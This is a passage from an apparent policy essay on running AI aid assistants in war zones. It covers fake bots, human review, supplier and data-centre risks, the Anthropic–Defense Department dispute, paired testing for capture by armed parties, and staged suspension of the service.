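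The SSU advises people to enter its bot only through its official pages or other verified sources, and to check the address for extra letters, symbols or underscores. Ukraine also has a public database of verified bots. Names and logos are poor evidence that a bot is genuine because anyone can copy them. UNN's *Scammers steal funds through fake Telegram bots* reports that fraudsters also use fake verification marks. Correct answers don't prove much, since a fake bot can copy them from the real service.

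Opening an official page may be dangerous in occupied territory, so people there need a way to check that leaves no trace on their phones, such as asking a nurse or volunteer they know. The agency can help by choosing an address short enough to remember. Posters with a scannable code are convenient, but someone can stick a different code over the original, so staff should scan their own posters regularly.

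The agency should also publish a short list of things the assistant will never ask for, such as a password, a payment, a soldier's unit or the location of troops. Users can then spot a fake that asks for any of these, even if it looks exactly like the real assistant. The list only works if the real assistant always follows it, so the agency can't later add a form that asks for something on the list. When a user is looking for a missing person, the assistant should explain how to contact a tracing service and let the service's staff ask the questions. Someone at the agency should also search the main platforms every week for copies of the assistant, report them and warn users.

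### What the Signpost trial found

Before the IRC let its earlier Signpost assistant near users, it tested the assistant for six months in Greece, Italy, El Salvador and Kenya. According to Annan, moderators and protection officers scored its answers against three standards, which Signpost defines in its quality framework:

- **Safe**: the answer contains no stereotypes, personal opinions or political statements, keeps confidences, and sends the user to an expert when necessary.
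- **Client-centred**: it is clear, simple and specific to the person's main concern.
- **Trauma-informed**: it matches the person's tone and offers suitable emotional support.

The pass rate rose from 52 to 77 percent, and staff said they worked about 70 percent faster. But nearly one answer in four still failed, so the IRC had a person check every reply and kept the most sensitive questions away from the model. The IRC deserves credit for publishing a result that showed its tool wasn't ready for use without human review.

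The pass rate shouldn't be read as a measure of accuracy. Signpost considered scoring accuracy separately but decided that its other standards partly covered it. A kind, clear answer might therefore pass with an outdated address, and a correct one might fail because its tone was cold. The IRC's own staff also did the scoring, and none of the four countries had a front line. According to *International Rescue Committee (IRC)*, later pilots included Libya, where armed groups are a more immediate danger.

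The International Rescue Committee has since relaxed the rule that a person checks everything. Its staff describe pilots in eight countries, in some of which the software deals directly with users. The Mexico pilot sorts messages by risk. Letting software answer without review is reasonable for a question about clinic opening hours. An agency in a war zone should make that decision separately for each function, since a service can be ready to give opening hours without review long before it is ready to give directions.

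### What human reviewers catch and miss

Aid organisations that use AI normally keep a person in the process. *Harnessing AI for Humanitarian Impact* (Mandefro, 2026), a review for NetHope, which helps non-profits with technology, found human checks in all 11 AI projects it covered, though it relied largely on what the organisations reported about themselves. A local reviewer can notice that an address is out of date, that a reply is cruel, or that a question about buses comes from someone planning to escape.

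Reviewers also miss things, especially when most of the drafts they see are good. Mandefro warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without questioning it. Suppose an assistant drafts 1,000 replies a day and 230 fail, the same 23 percent rate as at the end of the Signpost trial. Reviewers who catch nine in ten failures would let 23 through, and tired reviewers who catch half would let 115 through. Many of these replies would just have the wrong tone, but a few could be dangerous. An agency can test its reviewers by slipping known errors into the queue and counting how many they catch.

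An armed party may also pressure a reviewer into approving an error the reviewer has noticed. For example, a moderator whose brother is in a commander's prison might send people to the commander's office, leave some messages unanswered or copy a conversation.

Adding a second reviewer helps with one part of the problem but worsens another. Suppose an armed party controls two of an agency's 20 reviewers and the software assigns reviewers at random.

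| | One reviewer | Two reviewers, who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the armed party can get a harmful reply approved | 10% | 0.5% |
| Chance that the armed party can read the conversation | 10% | 19% |

The agency can avoid most of the extra exposure by showing the second reviewer only the draft reply and a general version of the question. The two reviewers should work in different places, since a commander who can threaten one person in an office can usually threaten everyone there. Requiring both to agree lets either one block a good reply, so a third person has to settle disagreements quickly.

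For the most dangerous subjects, such as evacuation routes, reviewers shouldn't be able to change the text. People outside the area can approve a fixed message, and local reviewers can only send it or pass the case on. A local reviewer can then truthfully tell a commander that they can't alter the message. Reviewers also need a way to hand over a case without giving a reason, because describing a threat in writing could endanger them.

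The agency should also name a senior manager who is responsible for the results of each function. Mandefro found no agreement on whether the developer, the agency or the funder should answer for harm from decisions that used AI. If responsibility isn't assigned in writing, the blame will probably fall on the moderator who clicked "approve", who may have had two minutes to decide and no authority to stop the service.

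If a person must review every reply, the service also stops when reviewers are unavailable. In July 2026, Ukraine began piloting an AI voice assistant for its employment service that answers when human operators can't, including during air raid alerts, according to the Ministry of Economy and Environment of Ukraine's *Ministry of Economy Launches Ukraine’s First AI Voice Assistant* (2026). This is sensible for questions about jobs. An aid assistant could likewise keep giving emergency numbers and first-aid instructions from fixed texts while its reviewers are in a shelter. It shouldn't give directions without review during an attack, when its latest road information is most likely to be wrong.

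## Choosing suppliers, partners and terms with authorities

An agency can choose its sources, languages and reviewers carefully and still not fully control its assistant, because other organisations supply the model, the computers and the permission to operate. The agency can lose its independence through any of these organisations, even without an attack. A supplier may also work for an army, a government may pressure the supplier, or the authority that holds the territory may allow the assistant only on its own terms.

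### Suppliers that also work for armed forces

An AI assistant usually runs on cloud computing, processing and storage rented over the internet. The largest cloud companies also serve armies. Under a contract called Project Nimbus, Google and Amazon supply Israel's civilian agencies, defence ministry and state-owned weapons companies, according to The Intercept. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) reports that NATO signed a deal with Google Cloud in November 2025. According to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, the US military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business.

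Sharing an AI supplier with an army can damage trust in an aid agency, even though it doesn't by itself let the army read the agency's conversations. Devidal argues that an agency's choice of AI supplier can affect how communities and armed parties see the agency, and that procurement checks should cover this. An agency that refused every supplier with a military customer would have very few left, but it can at least find out who a supplier's main military customers are before it signs, and prepare a truthful answer for a commander who asks what the supplier can read.

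### Attacks on commercial data centres

A shared supplier can also bring physical danger. On 1 March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Iranian drones struck two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone came down near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes these as the first documented deliberate military strikes on such commercial data centres. Moffet and Travers report that US and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran four days later.

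Customers' losses took months to become clear. AWS groups its data centres into regions and divides each region into separate zones so that one can fail without the others. In Bahrain the damage spread across several zones, and the whole region went offline in April. On 15 September AWS said it could not recover any data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three Emirati zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). Most customers had already moved, using backups where they had them.

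An agency whose only backup was in another zone of the Bahrain region would have lost both copies. Agencies need a backup in a different region, preferably far from the war. The article library, standing instructions, safety rules and test messages are enough to restart the service, and they contain no personal data if staff prepare them properly. Routine conversations can stay out of the backup, because losing two weeks of them does less harm than giving an armed party a second place to find them. But the agency should keep an encrypted copy of each open urgent case until it closes, since a caseworker may need it the next morning.

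Employees may also be in danger. Iran's Revolutionary Guard named 18 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Palantir, and told their employees to leave their workplaces, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations*. An agency that rents an office or a server room from such a company should include the threat in its security planning.

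### When shared computing may become a military objective

The law of war lets armed parties attack only military objectives, and a data centre used by both civilians and soldiers can become one. The ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) and Moffet and Travers explain the rules, which an attacker has to apply in order:

1. **Start from civilian status.** A technology company's buildings and employees are civilian unless something changes that.
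2. **Examine the particular facility.** It must contribute effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. An army that processes targeting data there would meet this condition. A contract to host military systems in future might also do so, because "purpose" covers intended use.
3. **Identify the gain.** Destroying, capturing or disabling the facility must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Without that advantage, the facility stays civilian even if an army uses it.
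4. **Weigh the civilian harm.** The attacker must count all reasonably foreseeable effects, including indirect ones, such as a hospital losing its patient records. It must call off the attack if this harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
5. **Take precautions.** The attacker must do everything feasible to avoid civilian harm, or at least reduce it.

Lawyers disagree about how the rules apply to a building that holds both military and civilian data. A lawyer quoted by The Intercept says that, on the dominant view, the entire building can become a military objective once it contributes to military action. Moffet and Travers argue that a bomb can't hit only the military servers, so attacking a mixed building may be indiscriminate and therefore unlawful. Both can be right, because a particular attack on a military objective can still be illegal.

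UNIDIR argues that the advantage an attacker gains by destroying a data centre must be assessed without counting backups, even though an army can often move its work to another centre and so may lose little. On that reading, spare capacity elsewhere gives a shared building no extra legal protection.

States must also take feasible precautions before an attack to protect civilians under their control. Moffet and Travers compare a shared data centre to a munitions factory in a residential area, and conclude that states must physically separate military and civilian computing. UNIDIR treats it as an open question whether the law requires this. The ICRC asks for physical or technical separation "to the extent feasible". According to The Record, it also advises companies to tell employees about the risks of military work.

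Iran said the AWS sites supported its enemy's military and intelligence activities. UNIDIR found no public information about whether the sites contributed to military operations, and Moffet and Travers conclude that Iran's attacks were probably war crimes. They lacked the information to judge the bombing of the Tehran sites. Their view of the Iranian strikes could change if evidence of military use emerged, and armies rarely publish where they keep their data.

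ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) warns that military AI makes shared clouds more plausible targets and may also weaken the human judgement that a lawful attack depends on. Aid agencies have their own legal protection, which the ICRC wants states to reaffirm. But an agency can't rely on that protection to keep its service running when it is one of thousands of customers in a data centre, because whoever plans the attack can't tell it is there.

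### The dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department

A government can also pressure a supplier without touching its buildings. The best-documented recent case is a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed them to use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

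In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February 2026 to agree, at a meeting three days earlier. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

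Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and in early March the department ordered its staff to remove them within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The government mainly argues that a private supplier shouldn't decide which lawful operations an army may carry out. Thayer (2026) supports this in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, saying that forces face operational uncertainty when a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful uses. The department also told the California court that it could no longer trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models. Its spokesperson said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox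 News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law didn't anticipate. It accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. Its lawsuits challenged the punishment as retaliation for its public views. The company now argues that the ruling against it gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

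The department had labelled Anthropic a risk under two different laws, so two courts heard the dispute and reached opposite results.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Federal appeals court in Washington | Refused to suspend one designation while the case continued |
| 27 August | Federal district court in California | Ruled for Anthropic on most claims against the other designation, finding unlawful retaliation and no proper chance to respond |
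| 25 September | Federal appeals court in Washington | Upheld the first designation by two votes to one |

The California judge noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The appeals court deferred much more to the government. In April it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing how the Department of War obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September it held that the Secretary was responsible for balancing the risks of new technology.

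On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of 20 November the court had not decided, so the designation the panel had upheld remained in force.

None of this shows that the United States changed an aid assistant's answers or obtained its data, and the court record describes a threat to compel Anthropic, not an order. But only three days passed between the ultimatum and the presidential ban, which should worry anyone who depends on a single supplier. Hegseth also barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. The California court found this unlawful, but an agency whose hosting company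 had defence contracts could have lost access to Claude before the ruling.

Anthropic's limits on military use existed only in the contract. The company had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see how the department used the model. For the same reason, an agency should be careful with a supplier's promise that soldiers won't use a product in a certain way. Refusing two uses also doesn't make a supplier neutral. Claude was still available for American intelligence and cyber work, and a commander fighting the United States would probably care more about that than about Anthropic's refusals.

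In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix this. An aid agency that asks about epidemics or blast injuries may meet similar refusals, so it needs a named contact at the supplier who can resolve them quickly.

### When a state wants to use AI in aid work

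Sometimes the authority brings the software. A state that controls the roads could ask an agency to follow its forecasts of hunger, or to scan faces with its equipment at a food distribution. Lewis and Wiheba (2026), in *State Reliance on AI for Humanitarian Activities in Armed Conflict*, offer a framework for judging such plans. They work at a Harvard Law School programme on armed conflict and wrote it for governments' legal and policy advisers. They found relatively few public examples of states relying heavily on AI for this work, so the framework is meant to shape decisions before they become urgent. It has five questions:

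1. Which legal obligations and humanitarian aims are at stake?
2. What assessments and judgements do those obligations require, such as deciding who is in need?
3. Which of these would the AI carry out or influence, and how heavily would people rely on it in practice?
4. Would this support or undermine the humanitarian purpose?
5. Could a legally responsible person still rely on the AI appropriately?

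The last question depends on what Lewis and Wiheba call cognitive agency. The law of war places duties on people, so someone must know what the law requires and intend in good faith to comply. That person must also be able to evaluate the software's output, challenge it and take responsibility for the decision.

In the first example, a liaison officer uses a model that predicts food shortages, population movements and safe routes. The model might reveal overlooked needs, but old or biased data could send aid to the wrong people. The effect depends largely on whether the officer treats the forecast as background, as a recommendation to follow unless something contradicts it, or as the decision itself.

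The second example is facial recognition at aid sites. The software compares each person with a register and reports a match, a non-match or an uncertain result, which an official then reviews. If 10,000 registered people came in a day and the software failed to recognise 3 percent of them, one official working eight hours would have 96 seconds to review each of the 300 cases. That is hardly enough time to question a frightened person through an interpreter, so in practice the software would decide many cases despite the official's presence.

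The framework sets no pass mark. It also assumes good faith, so it offers little protection against an authority that wants to exclude a community. An official under orders could review every case and still turn the same people away. Lewis and Wiheba do warn that the scans could expose people to surveillance, targeting or detention, which careful review at the gate would not prevent. An agency can still use their questions in negotiations, asking who can overrule the software, how many staff will review its errors, and whether a failed scan can ever be the only reason for refusing food. If the authority can't name a responsible official, that is important for the agency to know before it agrees to take part.

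### Three ways to supply an assistant

The agency can buy access to a commercial provider's model or run an open-weight model, which anyone can download and use on their own computers. It can also support a service that an organisation in the country owns and operates.

| | Commercial provider | Open-weight model run by the agency | Locally owned service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage | The provider and its home government can change or end access | Nobody can switch off the agency's copy remotely, but whoever controls the hardware can stop it | The host authority can press the owners through licences, taxes or arrests |
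| Cost | Low at first, then rises with use | High from the first day, even with few users | Wages may be lower, but the owner still needs equipment or a paid model |
| Skill | Contracts, testing and data protection | The same, plus servers, security updates and new model versions | Strong local knowledge, though security engineers may be scarce |
| Exposure of local staff | Lower if they can't open the log | Depends on where the machine and passwords are | Usually highest, because owners and technicians live under the authority |

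Whether it is cheaper to use a commercial provider or run a server depends on how many messages the service handles. In an invented example, a provider charges two cents a message, while a server and part of an engineer's time cost $60,000 a year. At 1,000 messages a day, the provider would cost $7,300 a year, and the two options would cost the same at about 8,200 messages a day. Both options also have further costs. Devidal lists specialist staff, risk assessments, training and lock-in (the difficulty of leaving a supplier once a service depends on it). He warns that agencies tend to count the short-term savings and overlook these costs.

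Devidal also points out that open-source systems are more transparent than closed ones, which helps an agency explain its choices. But an agency that runs an open-weight model on a rented cloud server still depends on the cloud company, so it has removed only one source of pressure.

The moral and practical case for local ownership is strong. People who live in the district know its languages and dangers, and they will remain when the foreign agency leaves. But an authority can question them at home, and a company's owner can't easily refuse a minister who controls the licence. Agencies can give local partners real power over the articles, priorities and budget without giving them the keys to conversations. Some partners will reasonably see this as distrust, so the agency should explain that the arrangement also protects them, and let them help decide where to keep the keys.

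In the invented district of valley and hill speakers, a combination would probably work best. People from both communities would write and check the articles. A commercial model could answer routine questions, with an open-weight model on a server outside the country as a backup. The backup may be weaker, particularly in the hill language, so it has to pass the same language tests before anyone relies on it. If it fails, the agency can use fixed pages of information instead.

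### Terms to settle before launch

An agency has the most bargaining power before people depend on its assistant. Once thousands of families use it, a supplier can raise the price and an authority can demand more, because the agency can't withdraw the assistant without hurting them. The following terms are a starting point that a lawyer would need to adapt to local law.

| Term | Supplier | Local partner | Host authority |
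|---|---|---|---|
| Data demands | Tells the agency about each demand unless the law forbids it, challenges improper ones and hands over as little as possible | Sends every demand to a named manager outside the country | Gets the totals the agency publishes, but no conversations, user lists or reviewers' names |
| Notice | Warns the agency 90 days before changing the model, terms or hosting location, and immediately after a breach | Reports threats and new conditions without fear of losing its funding | Gives written reasons and time to reply before restricting the service |
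| Exit | Returns the articles and settings in a usable form, then deletes its copies | Returns accounts and equipment, while its staff receive final pay and help with security | Lets the agency close the service and delete records on its usual schedule |
| Audit | Gives an independent auditor access to security records and the list of subcontractors | Lets auditors speak to users without its managers present | Has no say in choosing or licensing the auditors |
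| Exclusive access | Doesn't use the agency's data for other customers, including armed forces | Doesn't reserve places or early information for its own supporters | Gets no private feed, early notice or sole right to choose staff |

A contract can't override a law, and a supplier that receives a secret court order may be unable to warn anyone. The **data demands** clause therefore gives much stronger protection if the supplier has no readable data to hand over and partners have no key to the log.

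The contract should set a deadline in hours for reporting a breach, because the people affected may have to move or change their phone numbers. Breaches can also happen outside large central databases. The ICRC's 2026 paper reports one in the World Food Programme's self-registration app for Palestine. A supplier may resist giving 90 days' notice of a model change, particularly if it needs to fix a security flaw. The agency can accept an exception for emergencies if the supplier reports the change the same day, so that testers can check the new model's answers.

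The agency should practise its **exit** before it needs to leave. Staff can move the assistant to its fallback for a day, restore the articles from the distant copy and record what breaks. If that takes a week, an ultimatum like Anthropic's would leave users without answers for several days. The contract should also specify who pays for the move, because a volunteer group with the right to leave may be unable to afford it.

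Audit rights are useful only if someone can afford to use them. A small charity could share an auditor with other agencies that use the same supplier. Large cloud companies rarely let minor customers inspect their buildings, so an independent security report may be the best the charity can get. In agreements with authorities, the agency should avoid a clause that requires a new permit for every visit, a problem agencies faced in Yemen.

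Exclusive access is the hardest term to refuse, because authorities often present it as coordination. The government in the invented district might ask to see questions about its checkpoint so that it can "improve the service". The Front already wants to approve the caseworkers who serve the hills. The agency could offer both authorities the same monthly report and the same meeting to discuss wrong answers. The report would leave out any totals small enough to identify someone. Neither authority would see conversations or have the final say over staff.

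Identical terms won't always produce equal results, since only the government can withhold a national licence. The agency should still write the terms down and show each authority the terms agreed with the other. A commander is more likely to believe there is no secret arrangement if he can read the agreement, and local staff can point to it when an official asks them for a favour.

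## Detecting capture and deciding when to stop

An authority can sign fair terms and still break them. It has no reason to announce that it now reads the messages or picks the staff, so the agency will probably see only side effects, each of which can also have ordinary causes.

### Warning signs and their innocent explanations

| Sign | How capture could cause it | Innocent explanation | Check that helps tell them apart |
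|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from one area suddenly fall | Fighters block the service or punish people for using it | The network has failed, or people have moved | See whether other services on the same network went quiet too |
| Someone makes a new demand for logs | An armed party wants to find particular users | A health office is tracing an outbreak, or a funder is checking for fraud | Offer totals, and see whether they are enough |
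| Source documents change | An official is steering people to his own offices | A clinic has moved | Ask an independent source, and look for a pattern across the edits |
| Outsiders impose staff changes | An armed party is placing people who can read messages or choose who gets help | The law requires a qualification or registration | Find out who has the final say over names, and what the new staff could open |
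| Complaints cluster in one group | Reviewers are turning that group away | The assistant handles its language badly, or only that group knows how to complain | Send matched questions from both groups |

A sudden drop in questions to an AI assistant is easy to misread. *Supporting conflict‐sensitive, locally‐led humanitarianism in Sudan* (Carter and Satti, 2025) quotes a volunteer in eastern Sudan, away from the fighting, whose group posted its phone numbers online for displaced families. Network faults kept the families from calling, and nobody was there to meet them when they arrived. An assistant in that area would have received fewer questions just as more people needed help.

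The same study contains a close precedent for imposed staff changes. A local government worked with a volunteer relief group for weeks, then decided to replace it eventually with a new emergency committee because the volunteers hadn't registered as an organisation. Both armed parties in Sudan have used registration to control such groups. But some local authorities gave volunteers money and supplies, and some groups did register. The agency can therefore deal with officials without being captured, but it should worry when an official can decide who gets help or read the conversations.

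Complaints are an uneven guide, and a community that never complains may be getting the worst service, because many people don't know how to make a complaint. In consultations for OCHA's *Sudan Humanitarian Needs and Response Plan 2026*, 57 percent of respondents didn't know or weren't sure how to send aid agencies questions or feedback.

One sign alone is usually weak evidence of capture. Imagine 1,000 monthly checks on AI assistants, with capture under way in 20 of them. The number of questions from one area falls sharply in 12 of those 20 cases, but also in 98 of the 980 without capture. Only 12 of the 110 sharp falls, or 11 percent, therefore occur during capture. Suppose officials also press for edits in half of the 12 cases with capture but in only 5 percent of the 98 without it. Both signs then appear in 6 cases with capture and about 5 without, so when both appear, capture is slightly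 more likely than not.

These figures are invented, and they assume that the innocent causes are unrelated. A single battle can cut the network and close three clinics in the same week, which produces both signs without any interference. The agency should give more weight to signs that recent fighting wouldn't explain.

CDAC Network's *Flooding the zone*, which concerns coordinated disinformation in Sudan, argues that someone has to interpret signals in their local context as well as find them. In the invented district of valley and hill speakers, the agency should separately ask at least one trusted person on each side of the front what a signal means, because whoever explains it may be under the same pressure that caused it.

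### Sending the same question from both communities

The agency can check directly whether one community gets worse answers. In paired testing, staff send the same question twice, once as if from each community, and compare the answers. For example, they ask where to vaccinate a child, first in the hill language and then in the valley language.

Testers first write down what a correct answer must contain. The two answers don't need to be identical, since the nearest clinic may differ between communities. Testers send both messages within a few minutes of each other, from accounts with no history, and vary which goes first. Graders shouldn't know which community each answer was for. Every pair should ask a different question, because sending one question 200 times would mostly test a single article.

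Suppose the agency sends 200 pairs and gets these results:

| | Correct for valley speakers | Wrong for valley speakers |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct for hill speakers** | 140 | 12 |
| **Wrong for hill speakers** | 30 | 18 |

Hill speakers got 152 correct answers, or 76 percent, and valley speakers got 170, or 85 percent. In 158 pairs, both communities had the same result, so those pairs don't favour either one. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses only the other 42. If the assistant served both communities equally well, each of these 42 pairs would be like a coin toss, and about 21 would favour each side. The test measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

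(30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) = 324 / 42 ≈ 7.7

If the assistant were fair, chance would produce a value above 3.8 in about 5 percent of tests and above 6.6 in about 1 percent. A value of 7.7 is therefore good evidence of a real difference. The measured gap is nine percentage points, and the true gap is probably between about 3 and 15 points.

Sending each community the same questions makes the evidence stronger. If the agency had sent each community a different set of 200 questions and got the same scores, the equivalent value would have been only about 5.2, because one set might have been harder.

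The result still doesn't establish capture, since a model that is weak in the hill language would produce the same gap. The agency can repeat the test with both messages in the valley language, changing only the neighbourhood or the sender's name. If the gap disappears, language is the likely cause. If it remains, something else about the senders is affecting the answers. Running the same test before launch also helps, because a gap that opened in the week a new editor started points to the edits.

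Frequent testing produces false alarms. An agency that tests a fair assistant every month and reacts to any value above 3.8 has a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. With a limit of 6.6, the chance is about 11 percent. The agency should use the higher limit and repeat the test before taking any drastic step.

Reviewers under an armed party's control could also recognise the testers and treat them well. The agency should tell staff that it runs tests but not when, and change the testers' accounts regularly. Testers should check how the software ranks their invented emergencies and withdraw them before they reach a person, so that they don't take up a caseworker's time.

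Paired testing can't detect copied data, because someone who only reads the log doesn't change any answers. It also misses faults that affect both communities equally, such as the 18 pairs in which both answers were wrong. It can't show that a blocked network is keeping people away. It may also miss interference aimed at a few people. If a reviewer misleads only young men who ask about passports, 200 questions about water and clinics won't reveal it.

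To detect copying, the agency has to examine the records of who opened which conversations. It can also plant a decoy, such as an invented user with a phone number that appears nowhere else. If a caller to that number asks for the invented user, someone has probably read the log. If nobody calls, that proves little, since a careful thief may never use the number. The decoy must not mention a real family or address, because soldiers might go there.

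### Five steps from a small cut to closure

An agency that suspects capture can take many steps short of closing the whole service, but it has to write the rules for them itself. The *SAFE AI Framework*, British government-funded guidance on humanitarian AI, creates no binding obligations and gives no certification. The agency should therefore decide before launch who may take each step.

| Step | Who decides | How users find out | What users lose |
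|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off one function | The manager on duty, alone and immediately | A line in the chat, with another place to ask | That function, such as directions |
| Return to human staff | The head of the programme | The first reply says that a person will answer, and how long it will take | Speed, and the option of asking a machine |
| Stop collecting | The data protection lead, even if the programme objects | A notice of what the service no longer asks for or keeps | Follow-up, and transcripts for complaints |
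| Suspend | Either of two senior managers outside the country | Radio, posters and volunteers, as well as the chat | Everything except fixed pages of information |
| Close and destroy data | The agency's director and the data protection lead together | A closing date, other places to get help, and what will happen to the records | The service, and records they might need later |

**Switching off one function** does the least damage, so the manager on duty shouldn't need permission to do it. The World Food Programme took a similar partial step in Sana'a in 2019, when it suspended food aid but kept its nutrition programmes running.

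**Returning to human staff** helps if someone has tampered with the software, but it makes matters worse if an armed party controls the staff. If people in the invented district send 1,000 messages a day and each reply takes five minutes, the agency would also need about 83 hours of staff time a day, but six caseworkers on eight-hour shifts provide only 48. More than 400 messages a day would go unanswered, so the agency would need fixed answers for routine questions.

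The charity Solidarités International runs a chatbot in Lebanon that works this way. It uses no generative AI, and users follow set paths to messages that staff have written and approved. Pierluigi, de France and Weiss write in *Humanitarian organisations and affected communities* that many users preferred it to human staff for certain topics. They also argue that people must always be able to reach an aid worker about their rights, their protection or a sensitive situation. The agency therefore needs human staff in place before anything goes wrong.

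**Stopping collection** is the natural response to a demand for logs. If an intruder can read messages as they arrive, the assistant should also replace free text with buttons, because turning off storage won't protect those messages. Someone who presses "clinic hours" can't accidentally reveal that their son is hiding from the draft. The agency still has to deal with the log it already holds, and can delete routine conversations from it ahead of schedule.

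**Suspension** should need only one manager's decision, but both should have to agree to restart the service. The warning to users has to explain the risk and what to do, for example: "Don't send messages to this service. Someone else may be able to read what you sent after 3 March." The agency may decide not to name the party it suspects, because the accusation could put agency staff at risk. But it shouldn't call the suspension technical maintenance, because users who believed that wouldn't delete their messages or leave a house they had mentioned. Broadcasting the warning by radio avoids leaving it on people's phones, where a soldier could find it.

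Stopping a service suddenly can be very harmful. When American stop-work orders took effect in January 2025, 80 percent of Sudan's 1,460 community kitchens had to close, which reduced access to food for 1.8 million people, according to the University of Sussex's *When communities lead* (2026). Losing a chat service is less serious than losing food, but people may have no other source of information if the ministry has closed its own helpline. The agency should set aside enough money at launch for staff to answer phones for several weeks after a suspension.

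The agency should also consider which communities a suspension affects. If it turns off the assistant only in the hills because the Front has interfered, hill speakers lose a service that valley speakers keep. That may still be right when hill speakers' messages are in danger, but the agency should explain the reason to both communities and keep sending printed information to the hills.

The agency can restart the assistant in stages. CSRF's *The humanitarian system at a turning point* (2026), which draws lessons from Sudan and South Sudan, discusses phased engagement with authorities that meet minimum benchmarks. The assistant could similarly offer only general information at first, then add referrals after a month of clean tests and no new demands.

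**Closing and destroying data** has to happen in the right order:

1. Refer people with open urgent cases to another service, if they agree.
2. Move the records of staff edits and access to a safe country, since they may be the only evidence of interference.
3. Delete all other records, including backups and copies that partners and suppliers hold, and get written confirmation.
4. Destroy the key that unlocks the encrypted log.
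5. Keep paying for the phone number and web address for several years.

Destroying the key makes even a stolen copy unreadable, provided the copy is encrypted and the thief doesn't have the key. It is easy to forget the last step, which is to keep the agency's number. If the agency gives it up, an armed party could acquire it and receive messages from people who still trust the service.

### Whether to deploy an assistant at all

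This monitoring takes money and skilled staff, which an agency could save by not running an assistant. Annan argues that agencies should use AI because almost 260 million people need help while aid has shrunk by 25 percent since 2024, but doesn't think this need excuses weak testing. People in a crisis have the least power to refuse a technology or contest its errors, so Annan wants agencies to build nothing that a person can't audit or override.

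Annan's figures on savings come from other tools and are mostly forecasts. The teachers' chatbot aprendIA costs an estimated $0.20 per child. A system that finds unvaccinated children could cut the cost per child by 25 percent, but its pilots in Somalia had not begun when Annan wrote. These figures are better evidence for using AI in aid than for running a chat service within reach of an armed party. The Signpost trial, Annan's main example of careful testing, scored the quality of answers. Those scores wouldn't show whether one community got worse answers or whether someone had copied the log.

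Beduschi, a law professor at the University of Exeter, is more cautious. In *Harnessing the potential of artificial intelligence for humanitarian action* (2022), Beduschi argues that AI can help agencies act before a crisis, but that the benefit depends on the setting. Using big data to anticipate Ebola outbreaks in West Africa, for example, was not always as effective as investing in public health. Software that maps flood damage well may fail in a war because disinformation can corrupt its data. Beduschi later said, in a statement quoted in The Engineer's *AI could support humanitarian organisations dealing with armed conflict or crisis*, that in many cases "the sensible solution would be not to rely on AI".

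The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has taken a similar position. Its *Trying to square the circle* (2024) describes a policy of abstaining from AI where effective safeguards aren't available, and of avoiding it where it would make staff less able to be physically present. Staehelin (2025), speaking for the ICRC, said the organization would use AI only where it truly adds value.

Much of the disagreement is about what to compare an assistant with. Annan is thinking of places where clinics are closing, so even an imperfect service looks better than none. Beduschi's Ebola example compares technology with other ways to spend the money, and an assistant looks less attractive next to a nurse or a staffed phone line. An agency should therefore work out what its users would have without the assistant.

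Often they would use a commercial chatbot. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy found that most AI use in aid work comes from individuals adopting commercial tools, so an agency that refuses to build an assistant won't stop its staff from using AI, and probably won't stop the people they serve. This supports Annan's view for public information, since an agency's checked articles are safer than a general chatbot's guess about a checkpoint. The argument is weaker for functions that collect personal details. A trusted agency's log would hold thousands of conversations from one district, and a local commander could seize it far more easily than an AI company's records. Some people would use neither service, like the relief volunteers in Sudan who told Ali and colleagues that they distrusted AI's answers.

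Funding cuts can also be a reason not to deploy, because they remove the testers, translators and reviewers who make an assistant safer. An agency that can't pay anyone to test the assistant in the hill language doesn't meet Annan's own conditions, so Annan and Beduschi would both have reason to oppose launching it there.

### Who should make that decision

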